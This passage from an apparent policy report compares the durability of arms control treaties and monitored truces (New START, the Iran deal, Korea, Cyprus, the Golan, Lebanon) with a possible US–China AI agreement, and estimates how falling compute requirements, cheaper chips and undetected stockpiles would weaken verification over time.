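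Both governments said they would still respect the limits on numbers. They could count each other's silos and submarines by satellite, but without inspections it was harder to know how many warheads each missile carried. In January 2025 the State Department could say only that Russia had probably been close to the warhead limit for much of 2024 and "may have exceeded" it by a small number. An excess that small would hardly have changed the nuclear balance. Similar uncertainty could do more harm in an AI agreement if a modest amount of hidden compute were enough for a breakout, a secret or sudden advance that gives one side a decisive lead before the other can respond.

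In September 2025 Russia offered to keep to New START's limits for one more year, without verification. Trump said the idea sounded good, but Washington apparently did not reply before the deadline, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. In January 2026 Trump told The New York Times, "If it expires, it expires", as quoted by NTI, a nuclear security organisation. The treaty expired on 5 February. Twelve days later a State Department official denied that the two sides had even an informal understanding to observe the old limits, RFE/RL's *New START* reported.

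Political changes ended New START. The serious dispute over inspections grew out of the war in Ukraine, not a discovery about Russian missiles. After the treaty expired, US Secretary of State Marco Rubio gave another reason in an essay summarised by RFE/RL. He argued that two-party arms control had become obsolete because China's stockpile had grown from the low 200s in 2020 to more than 600 warheads. An AI agreement between the United States and China could meet the same objection if another country began to catch up.

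The expiry date also mattered, because both governments could let the treaty's term run out without either having to choose to leave, as one would have had to under an open-ended treaty. The text did not provide for a second extension.

### The Iran deal: compliance without survival

In 2002 an Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear programme. Years of inspections, sanctions and negotiations led to the 2015 deal between Iran and six powers: the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear work and extensive IAEA monitoring, and in return the powers lifted sanctions. President Obama's administration made the deal a political agreement rather than a treaty. This avoided a Senate vote the administration would probably have lost, but it also allowed the next president to leave the deal without a Senate vote.

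The first Trump administration left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018. It objected that the limits were too weak and that the deal ignored Iran's missiles and its part in regional conflicts. Some critics also doubted that inspectors could find secret work. Yet the IAEA reported that Iran was keeping to the deal, both before the US left and for a time afterward. Iran began to exceed the limits about a year after the US left, as the renewed sanctions took effect.

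The inspectors could follow the deal's breakdown as it happened. In February 2021 Iran withdrew the extra access it had granted under the deal, but basic inspections continued. Britain later told the UN Security Council that over sixty IAEA reports had described the escalation, according to a UN transcript. Inspections stopped only after Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, Nuclear Engineering International reported. That autumn the IAEA could again visit the Bushehr power reactor and a research reactor in Tehran, which the strikes had not targeted, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*.

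The Iran nuclear deal had an unusual provision against cheating. Under Security Council Resolution 2231, a party could trigger a "snapback" of the old UN sanctions, which would return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, so a veto could not protect Iran. The United States tried to use the mechanism in 2020, two years after leaving the deal, and failed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program and 2025 UN Sanctions Reimposition* (2026). Britain, France and Germany triggered it in August 2025, and the sanctions returned on 28 September.

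"Termination day", when the resolution would have ended the Council's consideration of Iran's nuclear programme, came three weeks later. According to Iran International, Iran, Russia and China say that it did end then, along with the IAEA's mandate to report under the resolution. Britain says the resolution is still in force because the snapback succeeded.

The Iran nuclear deal collapsed because of politics in Washington, and Iran openly breached it only afterwards. The IAEA could confirm that Iran was meeting its obligations, but the US government thought those obligations were too weak. The monitoring was also one-sided. Inspectors checked Iran's nuclear work, while the United States had promised sanctions relief that a new president could reverse at once. A US–China agreement with equal limits would avoid some of that imbalance, but new leaders in either country could still decide it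 was a bad deal.

### New technology and hidden breaches

The ABM Treaty is the clearest case of technology ending an agreement. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union accepted tight limits on missile defence, partly because neither could build a defence that worked well. By 2001 President George W. Bush's administration believed that interceptors could stop a small attack from a country such as North Korea, and it gave notice that it would withdraw. It did so because it no longer wanted the limits, not because of a Russian violation or because satellites could no longer check compliance adequately. Algorithmic progress could end an AI agreement in a similar way, by making a forbidden system more attractive or much cheaper to build.

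None of the agreements in the table ended because a violation went undetected, though undetected violations came closest to doing serious harm under the BWC. The Soviet Union joined that convention but secretly ran a large biological weapons programme. The convention had no inspectors, and the outside world learned of the programme's scale only from defectors, as Wasil and colleagues recount. The treaty stayed in force throughout. The secrecy may have helped it last, since governments that did not know about the programme had no reason to leave. How long an arms control agreement lasts is therefore a poor measure of whether it is working.

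### Verification strength in the Uppsala database

*Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements*, from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University in Sweden, describes a database that covers arms control agreements since 1817. In April 2026 about sixty specialists and students spent two days analysing it for lessons about AI. Their short write-ups are useful descriptions of the data, but they are exploratory, and the participants did not test what makes treaties last.

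Tefera, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, sorted 128 agreements by oversight and found that nearly 40 per cent had none. States concluded seventeen agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. Tefera and colleagues attribute the 1990s boom to mutual trust between states that all felt vulnerable. They also write that the most durable systems arose when adversaries had most to lose from undetected cheating, which sounds more like fear than trust. The INF case fits both accounts, since Moscow let inspectors monitor its factory gate as relations improved, and the Americans still wanted to look inside the missile canisters.

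Miars, Riley and colleagues, in *Trust but Quantify*, scored verification in 31 of the agreements on a scale from 0 to 100. The score combines six things:

- the number of verification mechanisms;
- how deep the inspectors' access goes;
- whether inspections start automatically or a state can delay or refuse them;
- how many stages of a weapon's life they cover;
- whether the inspectors are independent of the parties;
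- what the agreement provides for national technical means.

The number of mechanisms and the depth of access have the largest weights in the score. START I scores highest at 58.69, followed by New START at 56.84, INF at 53.74 and the Iran deal at 48.82. Open Skies scores 36.47 and the BWC 18.82. These scores are less precise than their decimals suggest, because the weights are a judgement. The team's online tool lets users change the weights and reorder the ranking. None of the six variables records how long inspections continue, so a treaty whose inspections end after thirteen years can score as well as one with no such end date.

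Agreements on more dangerous weapons score about 14 points higher on average, but with many exceptions. Miars and colleagues attribute the top scores to "political symmetry", meaning that Washington and Moscow had equal reason to demand strict checks and equal power to insist on them. This explanation fits the three nuclear treaties well but the Iran deal badly, since six powers bargained with one much weaker state and only that state had to accept inspections. Iran probably accepted intrusive inspections because it wanted relief from sanctions, so pressure can also produce strong verification. The United States and China are closer to equals in AI, and neither could easily impose inspections on the other.

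*Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, counts 99 verification mechanisms in the database. The parties themselves ran 58 of the 61 mechanisms in two-party agreements. Agreements with more members left nearly half of theirs to a new or existing international body, such as the IAEA. International bodies also handled nine of the thirteen mechanisms for checking a suspected breach. Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, found that such bodies use remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, at eight to nine times the rate of states inspecting each other. They also warn that states tend not to demand a special inspection when the suspected state has a powerful protector.

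The number of members also affects how long a treaty lasts. A two-party treaty ends when either party leaves, but the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty continued after North Korea left. The Chemical Weapons Convention survived Syria's use of chemical weapons, and its members suspended some of Syria's rights. The Open Skies Treaty has continued without the United States and Russia, its two largest members, but has lost much of its purpose. Adding countries to an AI agreement might similarly preserve its institutions, but would not replace the United States or China if one of them left.

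Strict verification does not seem to put states off joining. Sánchez García, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Signed but Not Sealed*, examined agreements that states had signed but not ratified, and found no statistically significant link between failure to ratify and the strictness of verification. They think domestic politics matters more, though they base this on earlier research and individual cases, not on the study's database. Their result is about whether states formally commit, and doesn't show how long they stay.

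### Do strongly verified agreements last longer?

*Trust but Quantify* scores eight agreements, and at first sight those with higher scores have not lasted as long. The four highest-scoring agreements have all ended. The three lowest-scoring are the Biological Weapons Convention, the Antarctic Treaty and a ban on placing nuclear weapons on the seabed, and all have been in force for more than fifty years.

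States adopt strict verification when they distrust each other and a cheat could gain a great deal. Those agreements are likely to be fragile with or without inspectors, so if they end sooner than others, that doesn't show that inspectors shorten treaties. The ban on nuclear weapons on the seabed needs little checking, and states give up little by keeping it, because few governments want to put weapons there.

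The sample also leaves out agreements that rivals never reached because they could not agree on verification, and those may be the closest parallels to an AI pause. START I and New START each lasted fifteen years because of their expiry clauses, so their length partly reflects what the negotiators chose. Four of the cases are closer to one piece of evidence than four separate ones, because worsening relations between the United States and Russia contributed to the end of INF and New START, Russia's departure from the CFE Treaty, and both countries' departures from Open Skies.

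A fairer test would compare agreements on equally dangerous weapons, between equally hostile states, with and without inspectors, but almost no such pairs exist. Following a single treaty over time gives weaker evidence but avoids some of these problems. INF survived for thirteen years after its inspections ended before Washington formally alleged a violation, and both sides kept at least roughly to New START's limits for most of the six years without inspectors. Short-term survival therefore did not require inspections in those cases. But in both cases, satellites could still watch large weapons that took years to build, and inspectors had already spent about a decade learning what the other side had.

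## How have some monitored truces lasted for decades without a peace settlement?

The two Koreas have never made peace, but the armistice that stopped their war in 1953 still holds. It has lasted more than twice as long as any of the nuclear treaties under which Washington and Moscow inspected each other. Cyprus has had a ceasefire line since 1974, and Israel and Syria kept to theirs for about fifty years. All three are monitored truces, in which third parties or joint bodies watch a halt to fighting while the dispute stays unsettled. They suggest that enemies can restrain themselves for decades without trusting each other, although monitoring may be only part of the reason.

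### How a monitored truce works

The armies stop where they are or pull back, usually leaving a strip of land between them that neither may enter. The strip prevents accidental clashes and makes an advance easy to see. The parties may also limit the troops and weapons behind it, which makes a surprise attack harder to prepare. Observers patrol the strip and report what they find. A joint commission or the observers' own officers investigate complaints of a breach, ideally before anyone retaliates. UN observers need a mandate from the Security Council, which must renew it every few months or every year. The truce itself normally has no end date, so it can continue after the observers leave.

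| Truce | Line or zone | Limits on forces | Observers | Who handles complaints | Mandate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korea | Strip 4 km wide across the peninsula | No extra troops or weapons, only replacements | Officers from four neutral states | Joint commission, five officers from each side | No expiry date |
| Cyprus | Buffer zone about 180 km long | No agreed numbers; both armies stay at their August 1974 positions | UN force | UN officers, who talk to each side separately | Once six months, more recently a year |
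| Golan Heights | Buffer zone about 75 km long | Caps on troops, tanks and artillery on both sides | UN force | UN officers, who talk to each army separately | Six months |
| Southern Lebanon | Line drawn by the UN in 2000 | Near the line, only the Lebanese state and the UN may have weapons | UN force | Meetings of UN, Israeli and Lebanese officers | A year at a time, ending on 31 December 2026 |

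### Korea: the inspectors left after three years

Military commanders signed the Korean armistice on 27 July 1953, after the front had barely moved for two years. They signed for North Korea, the Chinese forces fighting beside it, and the United Nations Command, the American-led coalition that had defended the South, but South Korea's government never signed.

The Korean armistice banned reinforcements to stop either side from building up for another war. An army could replace a worn-out tank with a similar one but not add a second. Sweden, Switzerland, Poland and Czechoslovakia supplied the inspectors, who watched five ports of entry in the North and five in the South. Mobile teams could investigate suspected breaches elsewhere.

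This part of the armistice soon failed. The United Nations Command accused the North of bringing in aircraft and other weapons by routes that avoided the ports. The four neutral states often split two against two over what to investigate, because each side had picked two of them. American commanders came to think the inspections restrained only the South. In June 1956 they suspended inspections in the South, and the teams in the North left as well. A year later the Command announced it would no longer observe the limit on new weapons, and in 1958 the United States brought nuclear weapons into South Korea.

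The joint commission lasted longer. Its officers met at Panmunjom, in the strip between the armies, and argued over shootings, infiltrators and, in 1976, the axe killings of two American officers. In 1991 the United Nations Command made a South Korean general its senior delegate, and North Korea stopped attending full meetings. North Korea then forced out the Czech and Polish observers and left the commission. Swedish and Swiss officers still monitor the truce from the southern side.

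Neither side has restarted the Korean War, despite repeated serious breaches of the armistice. Between 1974 and 1990, South Korea discovered four tunnels under the demilitarized zone. In 2010 North Korean artillery shelled a South Korean island, and the North has declared several times that the armistice no longer binds it.

### Cyprus: the same observers before and after a war

UN troops first went to Cyprus in 1964 to stop fighting between Greek and Turkish Cypriots. They were still there in July 1974, when Greece's military government backed a coup and Turkey invaded. The UN force was too small to prevent either. By the time the fighting stopped on 16 August, Turkey held more than a third of the island.

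The two sides in Cyprus never signed a formal ceasefire agreement. Instead, UN officers recorded where each army stood and have used those positions as the standard ever since. The buffer zone between them is a few metres wide in parts of old Nicosia and about seven kilometres at its widest. Peacekeepers protest if a soldier occupies an empty post or a work crew adds to a fortification, because the other army might build its own in response. In August 2023, Turkish Cypriot personnel assaulted peacekeepers who were blocking a new road into the zone, and the dispute led to negotiations rather than fighting between the two armies.

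About 800 UN soldiers can handle incidents of that size, but they could not stop the tens of thousands of Turkish troops in the north. Greek Cypriots have no hope of retaking the land from those troops by force, and Turkey already has most of what it fought for. The quiet may also have made a settlement less urgent. Greek Cypriot voters rejected a UN plan to reunite the island in 2004, and the truce continued.

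### The Golan Heights: fifty years, then an open breach

Israel captured most of the Golan Heights from Syria in 1967 and kept them in the war of 1973. The disengagement agreement of May 1974 bars both armies from a demilitarised buffer zone, called the area of separation, and restricts the forces each may keep in an area of limitation on its own side, according to JNS's *UN peacekeeping force along Israel-Syria border renewed for six months*. Within ten kilometres of the buffer zone, for example, each side could have up to 6,000 soldiers and 75 tanks. UN inspectors checked these limits about every two weeks.

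Israel and Syria fought each other in Lebanon in 1982, but the Golan stayed quiet. The truce also survived an interruption in monitoring. In 2014 Syrian rebels captured 45 peacekeepers, and most of the UN force moved to the Israeli side for several years. Syria's government was fighting for its survival by then and had little reason to start a war with Israel.

The Syrian government fell on 8 December 2024, and Syrian soldiers abandoned their positions. Israeli troops moved into the buffer zone, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu declared that the 1974 agreement had collapsed. Israel has said it will occupy the zone indefinitely, citing threats from southern Syria and the safety of the Druze minority there, according to JNS's *UN force in Golan Heights gets six-month extension*. TRT World's *UN Security Council extends Golan Heights peacekeeping mission for six months* reported that Syria's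 new government still supports the agreement, but that its UN ambassador accused Israel of violating "every word" of it.

More than 1,200 UN personnel remain. In June 2026 the Security Council unanimously extended their mandate to 31 December (Global Issues, *Security Council extends critical stabilisation force in Syria*, 2026). In October a UN envoy described daily Israeli operations in southern Syria, including checkpoints, searches and detentions, and again called for an end to the violations (Gungor, *UN calls on Israel to abide by 1974 Disengagement Agreement*, 2026). The UN easily detected this breach because Israel made it openly. But Syria is too weak to push the Israeli army back, and the United States, which can veto any Council action, is Israel's ally.

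### Lebanon: a mission that outlasted several truces

The UN Interim Force in Lebanon (UNIFIL) has operated since 1978, but the truces it monitored kept breaking down. Israel invaded again in 1982 and stayed in the south until 2000. After a month of war between Israel and the armed group Hezbollah in 2006, the Security Council also asked UNIFIL to help keep Hezbollah's weapons out of the border area. Peacekeepers could patrol the roads but generally could not search private property without the Lebanese army.

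Hezbollah built extensive military infrastructure there anyway and used it to attack Israel on 8 October 2023, according to The Times of Israel's *UNIFIL confirms it will start leaving south Lebanon when mandate ends*. Israel invaded, agreed to a ceasefire in November 2024, and invaded again in March 2026 after new rocket fire. Still, the border had been fairly quiet for seventeen years after 2006. Hezbollah was arming for most of that time, so both sides' memory of the last war probably did more to keep the border quiet than UNIFIL's control over weapons.

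Israel concluded that UNIFIL, the UN peacekeeping mission in Lebanon, had failed, and the United States refused to keep renewing it. In August 2025 the UN Security Council extended the mandate "for a final time", according to Khaleej Times' *UN Security Council renews Lebanon peacekeeping mission 'for a final time'*. Resolution 2790 requires UNIFIL to stop operating on 31 December 2026 and withdraw within a year. UNIFIL has confirmed that date, and its spokesperson told Anadolu that the withdrawal would go ahead unless the Council made a new decision, according to Yeni Şafak's *UN Council to decide UNIFIL future as 2026 mandate ends*. About 7,500 peacekeepers were still in place when he spoke.

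Six weeks before UNIFIL was due to leave Lebanon, the Security Council had not announced a successor. Arab News' *6 weeks before UNIFIL exits Lebanon, Security Council backs mission* reported that France was drafting a new resolution and that the United States wanted to keep the 2006 terms with some changes. Those terms can remain valid without UNIFIL, but Lebanon may have no neutral monitor on the line in January.

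### Do strong terms make truces last?

Individual truces can't show how much difference the observers made, because nobody knows what would have happened without them. In *Scraps of Paper?* (2003), the political scientist Virginia Page Fortna compared about fifty ceasefires in wars between states since 1946. She used hazard analysis, a statistical method that estimates the risk of war resuming at each point in time among the truces that have survived until then. This let her test whether the risk was lower where the parties had agreed to measures such as a demilitarised zone.

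Her main worry was that strong agreements might only appear to work, because enemies who were already unlikely to fight again might accept observers more readily. So she controlled for how decisive the victory was, how heavy the war's losses were, the two sides' relative power and other influences on the chance of another war. Stronger agreements still went with longer peace. Demilitarised zones, peacekeepers, explicit guarantees from outside states and joint commissions for disputes all affected how long peace lasted.

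According to Fortna's *Peace Time* (2004), which combines statistics with case studies, states usually put more effort into an agreement when peace looks hardest to keep. A simple comparison of strong and weak agreements would therefore make the strong ones look less useful than they are, and the same may be true of arms control treaties. Fortna's statistical controls address part of this problem, but they can't capture everything that makes a government want another war. Fifty ceasefires is also a small sample for separating the effects of measures that are often used together.

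Werner and Yuen (2005), in *Making and Keeping Peace*, think the terms of a truce may matter more than how it is enforced. If a government believes that another war would win it better terms, observers and guarantees will often fail to stop it from fighting. They found that ceasefires produced by third-party pressure, which they call "unnatural", were significantly more likely to fail. Ceasefires lasted longer after wars in which one side had consistently won the battles, presumably because both sides could predict the outcome of more fighting.

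The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Werner and Yuen accept that monitoring and penalties help, and Fortna accepts that some pairs of enemies are much likelier to fight again than others. They disagree about how much good terms can achieve when a party would rather return to war. Outsiders may shorten a truce by pushing enemies to stop fighting too early, and may lengthen it by promising to defend it afterwards. The same country can do both.

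The kind of outside pressure seems to matter too. *Third-Party Pressure for Peace* (Pechenkina, 2020) compared similar ceasefires from 1914 to 2001 with and without such pressure. Diplomatic pressure was associated with breakdown and military pressure with longer peace, while economic pressure had no lasting effect. Perhaps a country willing to use force is more likely to still be involved when one side is tempted to attack. The Golan truce is an exception, since it resulted from about a month of American shuttle diplomacy and still lasted half a century.

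### What kept these truces going?

Deterrence explains the peace in Korea better than monitoring, which can't explain much because most of it had ended by 1956 and more ended in the 1990s. The United States signed a defence treaty with the South within months of the armistice and still has troops there. The North has China as an ally and artillery within range of Seoul, and it first tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. Each side could expect to lose far more than it gained from a second war.

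The Korean truce has lasted even though the balance of forces changed. The South became much richer than the North, and the North acquired nuclear weapons, but each could still do the other terrible damage. The demilitarized zone between them, one of the measures Fortna found effective, also survived. It needs few inspectors because both armies watch it constantly for their own protection.

Cyprus and the Golan also suggest that monitored truces depend on military deterrence. UN troops were already in Cyprus when war broke out in 1974. They have stayed, and there has been no war since, while a large Turkish army has stood behind a clear line. On the Golan, the agreement and the observers did not change between November 2024 and January 2025, but the Syrian army collapsed. The force limits there had probably helped to prevent surprise attacks for decades, but they were no use once Syria had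 little left to deter Israel with.

Observers seem to have mattered most for small incidents. A commission or a UN officer could find out who had fired first, or get a new post removed, and the governments then had less need to retaliate. Some of those incidents might otherwise have grown into wars, though there is no way to know how many.

### How well does the comparison fit AI?

An army usually knows within hours if tanks cross a truce line, but a state might learn of a rival's covert AI project years later or never. AI agreements are therefore better compared with the parts of a truce that limit what each side may build or keep, which have a mixed record. The ban on reinforcements in Korea failed within three years, and the ban on Hezbollah's weapons failed despite the presence of thousands of peacekeepers. The caps on forces did better in the Golan, where inspectors had few places to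 search and returned every two weeks. Monitoring declared data centres would be a little like inspecting the Golan, while searching for undeclared chips would be more like searching for weapons in southern Lebanon.

A country also gains less by breaking a truce than it could by breaking an AI agreement. An army that crosses the line meets another that has prepared for it, and seldom wins the war quickly. A successful breakout in AI might leave the other country no chance to recover. The balance of AI capability could also shift during the agreement without either side noticing, which is much less likely with tanks. Korea suggests that a truce can survive a shift in the balance if both sides can still punish an attack. Plan A is meant to create that ability by letting each country destroy the other's new data centres, but a country can't threaten a data centre it hasn't found.

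Outside guarantors could do little to uphold an AI agreement between the United States and China. Small and medium-sized states can rely on a great power to defend a truce, but nobody could credibly promise to punish both of these countries. A monitoring force under the Security Council would also depend on both, since each has a veto. Either could refuse to renew the mandate, much as the United States did with UNIFIL, and so end the inspections without leaving the agreement or accusing anyone of cheating.

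Werner and Yuen's finding suggests another reason an AI agreement could be harder to sustain than the Korean truce. Two years of stalemate had shown the armies in Korea roughly what more fighting would achieve. The United States and China have no such test of what an unrestrained AI race would bring, so both could believe they would win it and remain tempted to restart it even if neither had cheated.

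Joint commissions are probably the easiest part of a truce to copy. Monitors at a declared data centre would sometimes find a missing chip or an unexplained rise in power use, and most of these would have innocent causes. A commission of technical officers from both countries that met regularly and could ask for records or a visit could settle many of these cases before a minister had to decide whether to call them cheating.

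## Why does checking compliance get harder as the years pass?

A joint commission can dismiss a question about a hundred missing chips only if both governments think that number is too small to matter. It may be too small when they sign an agreement but not several years later. Developers learn to reach the same capability with less compute, chips become cheaper and more numerous worldwide, and chips that inspectors missed at the start may still be running. Each of these lets a smaller hidden site do more. Nobody has observed this under an AI agreement, so estimates of its speed rest on past AI development, one detailed scenario and arithmetic.

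### How fast does the need for compute fall?

In their draft treaty, Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed to train an AI to a given level falls by a factor of three each year. To keep the same control over what people can build, inspectors would have to cover clusters as small as a third of the previous year's minimum size. Ho and colleagues (December 2025) put the yearly factor at about three in one estimate and about six in another. MIRI published a much higher figure for "catch-up" progress the same month, a factor of 16 to 60 a year.

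These figures measure different things. The lower ones describe the average trend in how efficiently developers turn compute into capability. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to repeat what another developer has already done. It can be much faster because a follower knows the goal is reachable, can read what the leader published, and may be able to train on the leader's outputs. Estimates can also differ because researchers use different capability tests or disagree about whether better training data counts as a better method.

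Which rate an inspector should use depends on the agreement. If a halt starts before anyone has built the dangerous system, a covert project has nobody to follow, so the lower rates are probably a better guide. Under a rising capability ceiling like Plan A's, a covert project can follow the permitted frontier, so the catch-up rate matters more, at least until the project reaches the ceiling.

Progress also comes in sudden jumps, which an average does not show. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. They worry that such a discovery could weaken an agreement without warning, whereas steady progress would alert the parties. Most advances are smaller. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* credits "mixture of experts", a design that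 uses only part of a model at a time, with cutting compute roughly twofold, or perhaps threefold in a highly optimised version from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

Some gains in capability need no new training. A new way of prompting an old model could make it much better at a dangerous task, and a limit on training would not prevent that.

### A worked example

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a dangerous capability needs 10^26 FLOP today. Nobody knows the real number. The MIRI draft lets people keep up to sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, without monitoring. Sixteen H100s running at 40 per cent of full speed deliver about 2 × 10^23 FLOP in a year, one five-hundredth of what the capability needs.

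If the requirement falls threefold each year, that gap closes in about 5.7 years. If it falls sixfold each year, the gap closes in 3.5 years, and if sixteenfold, in 2.2. Once the gap closes, somebody could train the dangerous system within a year on chips they had no duty to declare.

The draft's limits on individual training runs can be compared with the same 10^26 FLOP:

| Amount of training | Shortfall today | Years to close it at 3× a year | At 6× | At 16× |
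|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP, above which the draft bans training | 100 times | 4.2 | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| 2 × 10^23 FLOP, one year on sixteen H100s | 500 times | 5.7 | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| 10^22 FLOP, below which nobody needs approval | 10,000 times | 8.4 | 5.1 | 3.3 |

At the slowest of these rates, a developer could build the dangerous system after about four years in a run that needed approval, and after about eight years in a run that didn't. Inspectors could refuse to approve the first run, but they might never learn of the second.

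Scher and colleagues assume that the chips run somewhat faster than in the example above, at half of full speed and with less precise arithmetic. On their figures, sixteen H100s need a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, rather than the five years implied by the example. Under their assumptions, progress of threefold a year would close the 500-fold gap about ten months sooner.

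The limit of 10^24 FLOP probably already permits more capable models than it did when it was set. Scher and colleagues chose it with models such as DeepSeek-V3 in mind, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. If training becomes three times as efficient in a year, a run at the limit could then produce a model about as capable as DeepSeek-V3. They expected something like this and set the limit low to leave some room for it.

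### Would an agreement slow the research?

All these rates come from years when companies could research whatever they liked and their budgets were growing rapidly. Under a halt, many researchers would move to other work and the rest would have less compute for experiments.

The past gives some reason to expect that a ban on large training runs would slow algorithmic progress. Until 2022, developers followed a mistaken rule for dividing compute between making a model larger and training it on more data. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests two reasons the correction took so long: the mistake may not have mattered much until training runs became enormous, and finding it required many expensive runs. A ban would make such discoveries harder, and a covert project with few chips would gain less from them. But researchers could still find other improvements through small experiments,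 and a new approach to AI might need little compute from the start.

The slowdown would have to be large to support a long agreement. In the worked example, sixteen chips stay below the dangerous level for ten years only if the yearly improvement is less than about 1.9 times, and for thirty years only if it is less than about 1.23 times. Restrictions that substantially slow progress could therefore be enough for a ten-year agreement, but an agreement lasting several decades would require stopping most progress.

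### Should governments ban the research or publish it?

In the MIRI draft, Scher and colleagues try to stop most of it by restricting research into better general-purpose training methods, training spread across unmonitored sites, and better AI chips and ways of making them. A division of the treaty's technical body would sort these topics into controlled research, which governments must monitor, and banned research, which they must prevent. Nobody could fund, teach or publish banned research. Training runs above 10^22 FLOP could use only methods on an approved list, so an unfamiliar method in such a run would suggest that someone had been doing banned research.

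Scher and colleagues think governments could police banned research because few people can do the work. They estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical to frontier development. Officials could interview these people, track where they work, and place auditors in organisations whose projects came close to the banned topics. A large secret effort would probably attract notice. They are less sure that a handful of researchers pursuing a different approach on ordinary computers would.

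Plan A instead has companies publish their methods. Regulators try to ensure that most improvement comes from larger training runs, which inspectors can see, and companies have less reason to look for new methods because they can't keep them secret. Both measures might slow progress at the frontier. But a covert project could read everything the companies published, so it might catch up quickly. Members of the AI Futures Project reply that some advances would be hard for a small hidden team to use, such as huge collections of training tasks, software tuned to particular hardware, and methods that help only at large scale.

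Publication also helps inspectors, who would know what a developer could do with a given amount of compute and could set limits to match. They need this knowledge less under a ban that works, because methods barely change. A ban that one side secretly breaks is worse than either publication or a working ban, because the cheating state improves its methods while everyone else still relies on limits designed for the old ones.

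For an agreement of about a decade, publication may be the better choice, because it gives the two sides good information for adjusting the limits until the agreement ends. An agreement meant to last several decades practically needs a ban, because even slow progress would eventually bring dangerous training within reach of very small groups.

### Cheaper chips, and more of them

Better hardware and better methods both reduce the cost of training an AI to a given level, so *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, by Pilz, Heim and Brown, considers them together. As the cost falls, more people can afford to reach that level, and those who already could can go further. An agreement might hold back the leading developers through inspections at their data centres, while the number of people elsewhere able to reach a given level kept growing.

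The MIRI draft measures clusters by their computing capacity, so faster chips would not let owners keep more unmonitored compute, but they could buy it more cheaply. If the 2025 price of about $500,000 for sixteen H100s halved every two years (an invented rate), it would be about $16,000 after ten years, and many more people would own a cluster at the limit. More efficient chips also use less electricity, which makes a hidden data centre harder to notice. Scher and colleagues would restrict research on chip design partly for this reason.

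The total amount of compute also grows. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the compute used to train the most notable AI models has grown by a factor of 4.1 a year since 2010, mainly because developers built larger machines. In Plan A's scenario, the world has roughly 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029. If inspectors lost track of one in a thousand, 200,000 would be missing. A smaller percentage error can therefore be more dangerous than a larger one was a few years earlier. Scher and colleagues write that the risk comes from both the number of unmonitored chips and their share of the total.

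The MIRI draft allows the United States and China to cap yearly chip production so that neither can stockpile for a breakout. Plan A lets construction continue, so if a government seized its own declared data centres, its rival would have less time to respond.

### The chips that nobody finds

Inspectors would miss some chips in their first count. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, despite American export controls. Its median estimate is 660,000, or roughly a third of China's compute. Beijing could declare these chips once it joined an agreement, so inspectors would not necessarily miss them. But American sales records alone would be a poor guide to where they are.

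Public information is incomplete too. The dataset behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers* covers over 500 machines, which the paper estimates is only 10 to 20 per cent of all AI supercomputers. Intelligence agencies surely know of more, but other countries would struggle to check their claims independently.

Plan A's supporters are much more optimistic about what a joint search could achieve. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander says the AI Futures Project expects to locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips. Most are in data centres too large to hide, and chip companies' sales records would lead inspectors to many of the others. He assumes that China hides the remaining 1.5 per cent and uses it to train the most dangerous military AI it can. He writes that, by the project's calculation, this AI would need "somewhere north of a decade" to give China a decisive advantage. The project has not officially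 endorsed his post.

The project's supplement on covert projects estimates that China could acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute (80 per cent confidence interval) by the start of the deal without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. This assumes that China starts diverting chips a year beforehand and does it competently, and that the United States carries out Plan A's policies competently. The assumption about the United States is generous, because the scenario gives it unusually good judgement.

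Alexander concludes that the United States could account for at least 98.5 per cent of *China's* chips, but the supplement's range is a share of the *world's* compute. If China hypothetically held a tenth of the world's compute, 1.4 per cent of the world total would be 14 per cent of China's. China could therefore be hiding a far larger share of its chips than Alexander's wording suggests and still fall within the supplement's range.

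The estimate of a decade comes from comparing resources. In the branch of the scenario that follows a Chinese covert project, the project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, while legal AI research has around 100 million, or 200 times as many. The pause takes hold in 2030, when an open race would have needed only another year or so to reach superintelligence. One reader calculated that the covert project would get there in about 2044. If progress were proportional to compute, the covert team would need about 200 years to do that last year's work. The model behind the scenario must therefore already assume that extra compute brings diminishing returns, that the team learns a good deal from outside, or both.

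Even so, the decade holds only if the hidden stock is small, published research doesn't help the covert effort too much, and the deal begins before AI can do most AI research by itself. The branch has 500,000 hidden chips, but the project's median estimate was at one point 1.5 million. A covert effort that already had an AI able to do most AI research would need far fewer people and could improve the system quickly. Members of the project say they would worry much more about covert work if the deal started later, and that their team disagreed about the modelling.

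A total halt could make the same hidden chips more valuable than they would be under Plan A, where a covert project has to catch up with permitted AI that keeps improving. In a reply about long halts, a member of the AI Futures Project imagined a covert project with 100,000 chips that had made its methods ten or a hundred times more efficient by 2040, while everyone else made no progress. That project might then be only a few years from automating AI research.

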